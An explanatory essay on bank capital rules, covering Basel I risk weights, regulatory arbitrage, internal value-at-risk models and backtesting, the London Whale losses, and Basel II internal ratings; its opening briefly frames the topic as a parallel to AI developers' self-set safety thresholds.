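# Banks' own risk models, regulatory arbitrage and AI developers' self-set safety thresholds

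## Bank capital, risk weights and self-assessed safety standards

A self-assessed standard is a safety rule whose strictness in practice depends on measurements made by the firm it binds. Banks have long operated under such rules. Regulators set the amount of capital, mainly shareholders' money, that a bank must have behind its loans and trading positions, and since 1996 they have let large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate that amount. Developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems now publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that name capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability in a model that should trigger stronger safeguards. They also test their own models against those thresholds and choose the safeguards. Both industries raise the question of what happens when a firm measures the risk that determines how burdensome its own safety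 obligations are.

### What capital does

A bank funds itself mostly with borrowed money. A bank with $100 of loans might have funded them with $92 from depositors and $8 from its shareholders. The $8 is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders' stake shrinks to $3 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay $10, the capital is gone and the bank is $2 short of what it owes. Capital is a source of funding rather than cash kept in a vault, so the $8 is lent out with the rest.

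Shareholders may want a bank to hold less capital than society does, because limited liability prevents them from losing more than they put in. Suppose a bank can choose between a loan book that brings in a sure $2 after depositors are paid and one with an even chance of gaining $14 or losing $12, an average gain of $1. The safe book is better for society, but shareholders with $4 of capital do better with the risky one. They gain $14 or lose $4, an average gain of $5, and somebody else bears the other $8 of the loss. With $12 of capital, they would bear the whole loss and average only $1 on the risky book, so they would pick the safe one. Finance theorists make the same point by treating a bank's shares as a call option on its assets, a contract that pays out if the assets do well and costs its holder only the purchase price if they do badly.

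Ordinary lenders would notice a bank taking more risk and charge it more. Deposit insurance weakens that check, since insured depositors get their money back whatever the bank does. Economists call the resulting temptation to take risks moral hazard. Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, describe a large literature on how to control it, with remedies ranging from uniform capital requirements to insurance premiums that rise with risk. They add that all the formal analyses use highly simplified models of a bank. A weak bank can also harm its borrowers, because small companies may struggle to find another lender when their bank cuts back.

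Capital requirements can be too high as well as too low. Greenspan (1998), in *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, proposed that regulators require roughly as much capital as a fully informed market would if there were no safety net. By that test, requiring every bank to be as safe as a borrower with the top credit rating would be too strict, since very few financial firms outside the safety net choose to be that safe. Letting protected banks take risks that would give their debt a junk rating without the safety net would be too lax.

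### How a capital ratio works

The simplest measure of a bank's strength is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposure. It treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling shipyard alike. *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation* (Hinterschweiger, Neumann and Saporta, 2018) illustrates this problem by comparing British and German banks in 1930. The two systems looked about equally safe on a plain ratio of capital to assets. But British banks were almost a quarter better capitalised if liquid assets were counted as free of risk, and Germany had a banking crisis in 1931. Two countries are a small sample, but the German government drew the lesson and in 1934 brought in a law that in effect gave liquid assets a risk weight of zero and all other loans a weight of 100%.

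Modern rules extend the idea. Regulators attach a risk weight, a percentage, to each asset. Multiplying each asset's value by its weight and adding up the results gives the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), and the capital ratio is

capital ratio = capital ÷ RWA.

A bank with $100 of loans at a 100% weight has RWA of $100, so it needs $8 of capital to meet a minimum ratio of 8%. If the weight falls to 50%, RWA falls to $50 and the bank needs only $4, even though its borrowers are as likely to default as before. A bank that keeps its $8 can report a ratio of 16%, or double its lending to $200 and still comply. Whoever sets the weight therefore has as much influence over the bank's safety as whoever set the 8% minimum.

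### Basel I

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), known as the Basel Accord or Basel I, was the first widely adopted international rule of this form. The committee's members, then central banks and supervisors from twelve industrial countries, put the agreed standards into force at home. They wanted to strengthen international banks and to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting the rest. Banks had until the end of 1992 to reach the 8% minimum, at least half of it in shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. The committee preferred risk weights to a plain leverage ratio partly because weights do not deter banks from holding safe, liquid assets, and partly because they made it easier to count commitments not on the balance sheet.

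There were five weights.

| Risk weight | Main assets | Capital needed per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; claims on governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | $0 |
| 10% | Domestic public bodies below central government, where the national regulator chose this weight | $0.80 |
| 20% | Claims on OECD banks; claims of up to one year on other banks | $1.60 |
| 50% | Loans fully secured on residential property | $4 |
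| 100% | Loans to private companies and most other assets | $8 |

Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999), in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review of the Accord's first decade written for the committee, report that the average capital ratio at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. They are cautious about crediting the Accord, because investors were also pressing banks for more capital in those years, but they think firm standards made weak banks rebuild capital faster.

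Under the rule in the bottom row of the table, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, whether that company was the strongest in the country or close to failure. The Bank of England's *Bank capital standards the new Basel Accord* (2001) compares this flat charge with estimates of value at risk, here the loss that a portfolio of loans should have only a 0.3% chance of exceeding within a year. The estimate was 0.13% of the amount lent for companies rated AAA, the top grade; 2.95% for BBB, the lowest investment grade; 10.83% for BB, one step down; and 24.01% for CCC. The 8% charge was therefore far too high for the safe borrowers and too low for the risky ones. These estimates come from a model of credit risk, and such models were open to dispute, but the CCC figure is more than a hundred times the AAA figure, so the estimates could be well off without changing the conclusion.

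### The case for letting banks measure

By then, large banks had built finer-grained models to estimate how much capital each position needed to keep the bank's chance of insolvency below a chosen level. Greenspan reported that these estimates ranged from less than 1% to well over 30% for individual corporate loans. Regulators had good reasons to want to use these models.

One reason for using banks' own risk estimates was that a bank knows its borrowers' accounts and payment records. The obvious alternative was to rely on credit rating agencies, but the Bank of England pointed out that in many countries few companies had a rating, and that it was unclear whether the agencies knew more than the banks did.

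Another argument for risk-based capital was that a flat charge distorts lending. Very safe companies pay low interest rates, so a bank has a reason to drop their loans if they tie up as much capital as risky ones. A flat charge also makes capital ratios hard to interpret. Greenspan gave the example of a bank that holds 12% capital when its own analysis calls for 15%. Regulators would probably class it as well capitalised, although it is short by its own reckoning. Tying capital to risk should correct both problems.

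Supervisors could also let a bank use its own model only if the bank's systems were good enough. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) defends limits on internal models but credits the models with giving banks an incentive to build and maintain sound risk measurement. A standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the weights, does not give banks that incentive.

Some evidence suggests that finer rules work as intended. Hinterschweiger and colleagues studied British mortgages from 2005 to 2013, which spans the move from Basel I to Basel II. Under Basel II, banks with approved models needed more capital for mortgages that were large relative to the value of the home. In postcodes where those banks did more of the lending, loans below about 85% of the home's value made up a larger share of the total. The researchers acknowledge that the financial crisis, which fell in the middle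 of the period, may have affected banks with and without models differently. They also cite research on the same market in which riskier mortgages ended up at smaller banks without models, so some of the risk may have moved to other banks rather than disappeared.

When the Basel Committee proposed a replacement for the Accord in 1999, it thought that internal credit ratings could help give "a more accurate assessment" of how much capital some sophisticated banks needed, but it postponed the use of full portfolio models. Data on defaults were scarce compared with data on market prices, and research at the Bank of England had found that actual losses exceeded the models' estimates far more often than they should have. As a compromise, regulators let banks estimate the risk of their borrowers but put those estimates through a formula that the regulators set.

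Better data would not solve the problem of incentives. The internal figures that impressed Greenspan came from models that did not affect how much capital a bank had to hold against its loans. Banks used them to price loans and allocate funds, so they had good reason to want them right. Once the same figures set the capital requirement, a low estimate of risk saves the bank money whether or not it is accurate. Defenders of internal models can answer that supervisors check the estimates and that a bank that misleads its regulator risks misleading itself. Evidence is needed to judge how well those two protections work.

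### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging activities to lower a regulatory requirement without a matching fall in risk. Jackson and colleagues explain the motive by comparing capital rules to a tax. Bankers generally regard equity as much more expensive than debt, so a requirement to hold more equity than they would choose is a cost to them. They will pay lawyers and advisers to reduce that cost as long as the saving exceeds the fees. A bank can lower its capital requirement in this way by three methods.

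When risk weights depend on a bank's own estimates, the bank can reduce its required capital by understating the risk of its loans. Under an 8% capital requirement, giving loans a 50% weight when they deserve 100% saves the bank $4 of capital on every $100 lent. The bank need not intend to deceive anyone. It may just be readier to accept a model that shows low risk than one that shows high risk. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, in a research brief for the Cato Institute, report that German banks gave lower default estimates for loans under the model-based rules than for loans not yet moved to those rules, even though the loans under the model-based rules later defaulted more often.

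A bank can move risk to where the capital rule doesn't fully count it. In a securitisation, a bank sells loans to a separate legal vehicle, which funds the purchase by selling securities to investors. Suppose the bank sells $100 of good loans and promises to cover the first $3 of losses. Under the US version of Basel I, that promise required $3 of capital, dollar for dollar, while the loans had required $8. If losses on such loans almost never exceed $3, the bank has kept nearly all of the risk but cut its capital requirement by more than half. By March 1998 the ten largest US bank groups had over $200 billion of securitisations outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal on average to more than a quarter of their loans. Jackson and colleagues caution that banks also securitise for other reasons, so the total is only a rough gauge of arbitrage.

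A bank can also choose assets whose weight is too low for their risk. Under Basel I, a bank that shifted its lending from BBB to BB companies earned more interest without changing its capital ratio. The weights in the table above also favoured short loans to banks outside the OECD. A 13-month loan carried a weight of 100%, while an 11-month loan to the same bank carried 20%. Jackson and colleagues found that lending to such banks was more short-term than lending to equally rated countries in the OECD. They found no reliable evidence either way on whether capital rules drive banks into riskier assets, partly because the data did not show how risky the loans within each category were.

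Hinterschweiger and colleagues define regulatory arbitrage more narrowly, as changing the legal form of a position while its risk stays the same, much as a taxpayer might relabel income. They call the choice of riskier assets "risk shifting", which is closer to working fewer hours because of a tax. The distinction matters for the remedy because a simple rule has few loopholes but gives banks a reason to choose riskier assets, while a detailed rule weakens that incentive but adds loopholes. They conclude that regulators need several different kinds of rules at once.

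Arbitrage can also do some good. Greenspan called it a "safety-valve" because securitisation lets a bank stay in a safe line of business that it would otherwise have to leave when a rule requires $8 of capital against loans that warrant $1. But he also recognised that a bank that sells off its safest loans keeps the ones for which 8% is too little, and that its reported capital ratio does not show the change.

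### Four questions about any self-assessed standard

A firm's freedom under such a standard depends on who writes the standard, who measures the risk, who checks the measurement, and who decides the consequences. Under Basel I, regulators set the risk weights, and a bank had to measure little more than the size and category of each loan. Supervisors could check those categories against the bank's books, and the 8% rule determined the minimum capital the bank had to hold.

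With internal models, banks measure their own risk and write some of the rules for doing so. According to Arnal and Lannoo's comparison of the two approaches, the bank defines the method within regulatory parameters and subject to supervisory approval. Supervisors still check the bank's work, and the minimum ratio still determines how much capital it must hold against its risk-weighted assets (RWA). Under Basel III, the current standard, an output floor also limits how far the models can reduce a bank's total RWA.

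Better checking mainly prevents banks from understating risk. Even if a supervisor verified every estimate perfectly, banks could still move assets outside the rule's scope or choose assets whose risk weights are too low. Both practices developed under Basel I, when banks measured almost nothing for themselves.

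## Banks' own models of trading risk since 1996

Basel I required banks to hold capital against the risk that borrowers fail to repay. It required none against market risk, the risk of losing money because market prices move, although large banks traded bonds, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standardised approach for market risk. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Market Risk Amendment of January 1996 let them choose between the standardised approach and an internal model approved by their supervisor. Member countries had until the end of 1997 to put the rule into force.

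Some banks wanted credit for modelling specific risk, the risk that one company's bond or share moves differently from the market. According to the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), these banks offered little evidence that their models captured this risk for debt securities. The committee therefore made banks that modelled specific risk hold at least half the capital that the standardised approach required for it.

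### Value at risk and the capital charge

The charge for a bank with a model is based on value at risk (VaR). Suppose the bank leaves a portfolio's positions unchanged for the next ten trading days. The portfolio's ten-day 99% VaR is the smallest amount for which the probability of a larger loss over that period is no more than 1%. If ten-day gains and losses average zero and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), VaR is 2.33 times their standard deviation. A standard deviation of $43 million then gives a VaR of about $100 million.

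Banks can estimate value at risk (VaR) in several ways. In one common method, they apply each price change from the past one to three years to today's portfolio and calculate the resulting gain or loss. In another, they assume that price changes follow a particular distribution, and estimate how much each price varies and how closely prices move together. The Basel Committee required at least one year of data but left much of the rest of the method to the banks. It also let them multiply a one-day VaR by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure.

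A 99% VaR does not measure how bad the worst 1% of outcomes are. A bet with a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion and no chance of any other loss has a 99% VaR of zero.

The capital charge for a bank with an approved model is

charge = the larger of yesterday's VaR and k × the average VaR of the past 60 trading days,

where k is a multiplier of at least 3. With a steady VaR of $100 million, the bank needs $300 million of capital. To combine this with the rules for loans, the bank multiplies the charge by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, and adds the result to its RWA.

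Many banks objected to the multiplier. Some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one, and others warned that a high multiplier would discourage banks from using models at all. The committee replied that losses can build up over more than ten days. It added that models can fail because extreme price moves are more common than the normal distribution implies, volatility can change abruptly, and no model captures exceptional events well. In December of that year, the Basel Committee (1996) estimated from major banks' actual portfolios that models would generally produce a lower charge than the standardised approach, even with the multiplier at 3. It regarded this as a fair reward for diversification and an incentive to build good models.

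The new approach had serious arguments in its favor. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), two vice presidents of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expected it to have only a modest effect on total capital but to match each bank's capital charge much more closely to its true risk. They also thought that published model results would let supervisors and investors compare banks. The Chicago Fed argued more generally that firms know more about their business than regulators do, so they can often meet a public goal more cheaply if the regulator sets the goal and leaves the method to them.

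### Backtesting

Trading results come in every day, which makes risk models for trading much easier to check. Backtesting compares these results with the model's estimates. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the procedure.

1. Each day the bank records its 99% VaR for a one-day period. Ten-day results would be a poor test, because a trading desk changes its positions a great deal in ten days.
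2. It compares that figure with its actual trading result the next day. A loss larger than VaR counts as an exception.
3. Every quarter it counts the exceptions over the past 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce 2.5 on average.
4. The supervisor uses the count to set the multiplier.

Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, where the multiplier stays at 3. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises in steps unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The committee placed the burden of proof on the bank, though it did not want to punish bad luck. Ten or more exceptions put the bank in the red zone, where the multiplier should go to 4 almost automatically. A supervisor who finds severe problems can also forbid the bank to use the model to calculate its capital requirement.

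The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off works well. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year. But a model whose VaR covers only 98% of days, and so has twice as many exceptions as it should, has a 43.9% chance of landing in the green zone. At 97% coverage the chance is 12.8%. These figures assume that each day is independent of the last, which is least true in a crisis, when turbulent days tend to cluster.

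Trading results are also an imperfect test of a model. If a bank counts fees from customers as trading income, the fees offset some losses and hide exceptions. Trades made during the day can create exceptions by adding losses that the model was not meant to predict. The committee therefore urged banks to test their models against both their actual results and the results that unchanged positions would have produced.

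### What a low estimate costs a bank

A bank whose true VaR is $100 million must hold $300 million of capital if it reports that figure. If it reports $70 million, its capital charge depends on how many exceptions follow.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Charge on a reported VaR of $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | $210 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $238 million |
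| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $245 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $255.5 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $262.5 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $269.5 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $280 million |

Every figure in the last column is below $300 million. If trading results follow a normal distribution, this bank would have about 13 exceptions a year and would usually be in the red zone, yet it would still hold $20 million less capital than an honest bank. Any bank that reports less than three quarters of its true VaR would also hold less capital than an honest one, because the multiplier can rise by only a third.

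Smaller understatements do not benefit the bank in this way, but the penalty for them is mild. The committee chose the steps in the yellow zone roughly to bring the charge back to what an accurate model would have given. A bank that reports $80 million would expect about eight exceptions, which raise the multiplier to 3.75 and the charge to $300 million, the accurate amount. The higher multiplier therefore removes the saving, but only after a delay and without any further charge. Extra scrutiny in the yellow zone is also a burden, but the main deterrent against a large understatement is the supervisor's power to reject the model, which would usually send the bank back to a higher standardised charge. The strength of that deterrent depends on whether supervisors are willing to use their power.

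### The precommitment proposal

Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, proposed that regulators penalize banks for bad results instead of checking their models. The Fed asked for public comment on the idea in July 1995, before the Basel rule was final. Under their scheme, called precommitment, a bank names the largest trading loss it expects over a set period, perhaps three or six months, and that amount becomes its capital charge. If its cumulative losses exceed the amount, it pays a penalty that the regulator announced in advance.

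The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) gave two reasons for considering precommitment. First, nobody can estimate a 99th-percentile loss with much precision, so backtests have little power to detect a model that badly underestimates losses. Second, a bank's safety depends on how it manages risk as well as how it measures it, so a bank with strict limits and managers who cut positions quickly may need less capital than another bank with an identical portfolio. Under precommitment, managers would take all of this into account when choosing the amount to commit, and they would have a reason to improve every part of risk management.

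A simple version shows how the incentive works. Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank c for the period, and the regulator fines it f for every dollar by which losses exceed its commitment. One more dollar of commitment costs c and saves f whenever losses turn out to be larger than the commitment. The bank therefore raises its commitment until

probability that losses exceed the commitment = c ÷ f.

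If each dollar of capital costs the bank 2 cents and each dollar of loss above its chosen amount brings a $2 fine, the bank chooses an amount that it expects its losses to exceed 1% of the time. The regulator gets the 99% standard without inspecting the bank's model. But it needs to know roughly what capital costs the bank, and the bank needs to believe that the regulator will collect the fine.

The scheme's weakness is limited liability. A $200 million fine is no worse than a $50 million one for the shareholders of a bank with $50 million of capital left, so the bank can commit to a low maximum loss and still take large risks. The Fed raised this objection and asked whether limiting the scheme to well-capitalised banks would deal with it. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, later analysed how the scheme would interact with the incentives that deposit insurance creates.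 Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre-Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, treated the bank's capital as an option and concluded that precommitment works only for a bank that cannot fail, which does not need it.

A limit on eligibility would help only if regulators noticed in time that a bank had become weak. The threat of penalties was also less credible because the Fed wanted the right to suspend them during extreme market turmoil, when many banks would owe them. The Fed acknowledged that the prospect of a waiver might weaken the incentive. The Basel rules stayed with models and backtests, but *Applying the Pre-Commitment Approach to bottom-up Stress tests* later proposed a version of pre-commitment for tests of how banks would fare in a severe downturn.

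### Did banks under-report their trading risk?

Under the Basel rules too, a weak bank gains most from reporting a low VaR, because it needs the capital now and may be able to raise it more cheaply by the time exceptions accumulate. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng tested whether banks act on this incentive in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017). They collected the VaR and exceptions reported by 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013 (497 bank-quarters).

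A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR but still have an exception on only one day in a hundred. Risk-taking therefore should not affect the number of exceptions, while under-reporting should raise it. The researchers therefore used exceptions to detect under-reporting, relating each bank's exceptions in a quarter to its equity, as a share of assets, at the start of that quarter. They compared each bank with its own average and removed the effect of shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

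When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The researchers roughly estimate that this corresponds to reporting a VaR about 20% too low, which would cut a fifth from a market-risk charge that averaged $1.7 billion across the banks in 2008. The relationship was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and at banks whose share price had just fallen. It was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when a one standard deviation drop in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

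Weak banks may have had bad models rather than deliberately understated their risk. A bank unprepared for the financial crisis would have lost equity and been surprised by price moves at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues looked at the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank just inside the green zone has a reason to be careful, because one or two more exceptions would bring scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank that already expects to be in the yellow zone has less reason to be careful. Model quality should not change suddenly at the border, but banks on the yellow side averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 on the green side. They also found that reported VaR responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little equity, which suggests that weak banks took advantage of their freedom over how to estimate volatility.

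This is good evidence that incentives affected the estimates, though the size of the effect is less certain. Only 24 observations fell on the yellow side, and exceptions tend to cluster, so a bank with several recent ones may have been using an outdated model in a turbulent period. The banks also didn't always under-report their risk. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions. The banks averaged only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013, so in calm years their estimates were too high, if anything. From 2007 to 2009 the average was 1.52. UBS, which lost heavily on mortgage securities, had 25 exceptions in its worst quarter. This pattern is worse for a supervisor than a steady bias, because the estimates were too low when banks were weakest.

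### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades in its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The office's London traders had taken such large positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default, that other traders called one of them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on nearly 90,000 documents and the bank's own task force report. Together, the two reports give an unusually detailed account of how a bank came to adopt a model that lowered its measured risk.

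In 2011 the bank had ordered the office to reduce its RWA ahead of Basel III. The direct way to do this was to sell positions. On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, sent his superior a plan to cut RWA by $13 billion within about three months. He expected $7 billion of the cut to come from changing models, with only $0.5 billion of that from a new VaR model.

That VaR model became urgent in January. The office had an internal VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank had one of $125 million, both for one-day losses at 95% confidence rather than the 99% in the Basel rule. On 16 January the office exceeded its limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit for four days. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, received notices of the breach. The office's chief risk officer wrote that the most important remedy was the new model, which he expected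 to cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. Martin-Artajo told Patrick Hagan, who was developing the model, to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Management temporarily raised the bank-wide limit, and the bank's model reviewers approved the new model at the end of the month.

Nobody lowered the office's $95 million limit to match the new model, which gave a VaR 44% lower for the same positions, so the limit allowed about as much risk as a $170 million limit would have under the old model. The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012, and the office never breached its VaR limit again.

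The model also contained errors. Hagan had no automated data feed, so he spent hours each day typing figures into spreadsheets. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that an error in one formula lowered VaR. The bank's task force thought that one of the calculation errors had probably halved the volatility used in the estimate. The reviewers did not know about the errors when they approved the model, but they had described the manual calculation as "error prone" and asked the office to automate it. Nobody then checked whether it had. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure and may have been more willing to overlook such flaws. The bank went back to the old model in May.

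The traders believed that the old model overstated their risk, and the bank's task force also recorded the view that it was too conservative. The traders' wish for a lower number doesn't prove that the new model's number was wrong. But before the new models were finished, the office had projected how much capital relief each would bring, and it treated a new model as a substitute for selling positions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no other significant action by the bank to reduce VaR.

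Another of the bank's models, the comprehensive risk measure, estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. Its estimate reached $6.3 billion in late February, more than three times its level in early January, which was a clear warning. The estimate was close to the final loss partly by luck. The office's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the figures looked "like garbage", and the traders tried to have the method changed.

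JPMorgan's own interest in accurate figures did not protect it. The people whose trading VaR restricted wanted a lower figure, and the rest of the bank failed to stop them. Shareholders bore the loss, which they could afford because the bank still made a record profit of $21.3 billion that year. In its *Form 8-K* (2013), the bank reported that it had replaced the office's senior management and improved its oversight of models, and that its board had halved Dimon's pay. US bank supervisors had not objected to the model when the bank introduced it. After the losses, the lead examiner of trading at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, called the bank's implementation of it "shocking".

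### Stressed VaR and the trading-book review

By then regulators were already fixing the rule. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that a short run of calm prices could produce a very low VaR, which is what led to the exceptions of 2007 to 2009. Basel 2.5, a package of changes agreed in 2009, added a capital charge for stressed VaR. The bank calculates the same ten-day 99% VaR for its current portfolio, but uses prices from a twelve-month period of severe stress. It adds this charge to the existing one, each with a multiplier of at least 3. With both multipliers at 3, a bank with a current VaR of $100 million and a stressed VaR of $250 million needs $1,050 million of capital instead of $300 million.

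Stressed VaR makes the charge less dependent on recent markets. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC proposed the US version in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2011), partly to make the requirement less procyclical, meaning less prone to fall in good times and jump in bad ones. Basel 2.5 also introduced the comprehensive risk measure and new charges for defaults, downgrades and securitisations. But banks still calculated most of these figures with their own models. In his plan of December 2011, Martin-Artajo expected a new model for the comprehensive risk measure to save $5 billion of RWA and a new stressed VaR model to save $1.5 billion.

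The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which the Basel Committee published in 2016 and revised in 2019, replaces VaR in the capital charge with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes, and bases the estimate on a period of stress. For the bet with a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion, VaR is zero but expected shortfall is $360 million, because the loss occurs in 36% (0.9/2.5) of those worst outcomes. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, so the change matters most for portfolios with rare, large losses. Banks must also assume that some positions would take much longer than ten days to sell.

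The review also requires models to be approved for each trading desk rather than for the bank as a whole. A desk must pass two tests to keep using a model. The first is a backtest, which it fails with more than 12 exceptions in a year against a 99% VaR. The second compares the risk model's daily gains and losses with those from the bank's own pricing systems, to catch a model that leaves out something important. A desk that fails either test outright must use the standardised approach. In the earlier example, a desk that reported 70% of its true VaR would average about 13 exceptions a year, just over the limit.

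This means a desk loses its model largely automatically, whereas the decision used to depend on a supervisor's judgement. The multiplier for the whole bank has changed less. It now ranges from 1.5 to 2, so exceptions can still add at most a third to the charge. Countries have been slow to adopt the review, and US agencies were still proposing changes to their capital rules in March 2026.

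## Basel II and banks' own estimates of loan losses

For most banks, lending is a bigger source of risk than trading. Under Basel I, a bank's own view of its borrowers had no effect on the capital it had to hold against their loans. The Basel Committee changed this in June 2004 with the Basel II agreement. Its internal ratings-based approach (IRB) lets a bank estimate how likely its borrowers are to default and, in some cases, how much it would lose if they did. The bank then puts those estimates into the committee's formula.

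### Three pillars and three methods

The committee divided Basel II into three "pillars". Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital for credit risk, market risk and, for the first time, operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and system failures. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review each bank and can demand more capital for risks that Pillar 1 misses. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information about their risks, in the hope that investors will avoid badly run banks.

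For credit risk, banks could use a standardised approach or one of two versions of the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The methods differ in who supplies three numbers. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the exposure that the bank then loses. The exposure at default is the amount the borrower will owe when it defaults, including anything more it draws on a credit line before then.

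| Method | PD | LGD | Exposure at default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | Not used; the regulator sets the risk weight | Not used | Set by rule |
| Foundation IRB | Bank | Regulator | Regulator |
| Advanced IRB | Bank | Bank | Bank |

The foundation version applies only to loans to companies, banks and governments. For mortgages and other retail loans, a bank on IRB estimates all three numbers.

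The standardised approach also became more fine-grained. The risk weight was 20% for loans to companies with a top credit rating, 150% for companies rated below BB−, and still 100% for unrated companies. The weight on ordinary mortgages fell from 50% to 35%. *The Sub-prime Crisis* (2008), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, compares these weights with IRB, which it describes as coming "close to letting banks set their own Pillar 1 capital, with supervisory oversight".

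The committee's 2004 text aimed to keep total required capital in the banking system about the same while giving banks a reason to adopt more advanced methods such as IRB. Feess and Hege (2004) report in *The Basel II Accord* that the committee had announced a 2–3% reduction in required capital for IRB banks compared with the same portfolio under the standardised approach. They write that IRB was appealing because banks were rapidly getting better at rating borrowers and had to do that work anyway, so there was little sense in regulators repeating it.

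### Approval and the use test

A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval of its rating systems before it could use its own estimates. It had to base those estimates on at least five to seven years of data that included an economic downturn.

The committee also imposed a "use test". The ratings and loss estimates that a bank used in the formula had to play an essential part in how it approved loans, managed risk and allocated capital internally. Supervisors were supposed to reject a rating system built only to calculate the capital requirement. The estimates a bank used internally did not have to be identical to those in the formula, because it might reasonably price a ten-year loan on its default risk over ten years rather than one.

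The use test was a serious attempt to deal with the incentive problem. If a bank prices its loans with the same estimates that determine its required capital, a low estimate reduces that capital but also leads the bank to undercharge. Suppose a bank estimates a mortgage's PD at 0.5% when it is really 1%, and would lose 20% of the loan in a default. It then undercharges for expected losses by 10 cents a year on every $100 lent. Under the IRB formula, the low estimate also reduces its required capital by about 76 cents. If equity costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than debt, that saves it about 8 cents a year, slightly less than it loses by undercharging.

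This only works if the bank's estimates determine its prices. In a competitive mortgage market, a bank mostly charges what its rivals charge, so the estimate affects little except the capital requirement. A supervisor can check that loan officers see a rating on their screens, but it is much harder to check whether a worse rating would have changed their decisions.

### The formula

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning behind the formula. For a mortgage, the capital required per dollar of exposure is

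K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD.

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse. The RWA is K times the exposure times 12.5, the same multiplier as in the market-risk rule. A further factor raises the requirement for longer loans to companies, banks and governments.

The formula assumes that each borrower, whether a person or a company, has assets whose value goes up and down, and that the borrower defaults if the value falls below a threshold. G(PD) gives that threshold. For example, a PD of 1% puts it 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The value of a borrower's assets changes partly because of events that affect only that borrower, and partly because of a single factor common to all borrowers, which the committee interprets as the state of the global economy.

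The correlation R measures how much the common factor matters. If R were zero, defaults in a large loan book would almost exactly match the average every year, and the bank would need no capital for unexpected losses. With a higher R, more borrowers default together in a bad economy. The committee set R at 0.15 for mortgages, 0.04 for credit cards and similar revolving credit, and between 0.12 and 0.24 for large companies.

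G(0.999) stands for an economy so bad that a worse one should occur only once in a thousand years. The expression inside N therefore converts the PD of an average year into the default rate of that terrible year. Multiplying that rate by LGD gives the share of the loans that the bank would lose. The last term, PD × LGD, subtracts the loss that the bank expects in an average year, because the bank should already cover that loss through its interest rates and the money it sets aside for bad loans, which leaves capital to cover the rest.

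The table works through two $100 mortgages with an LGD of 20%.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Loss in that year | $2.21 | $1.35 |
| Minus expected loss | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Capital required | $2.01 | $1.25 |
| Risk weight | 25% | 16% |

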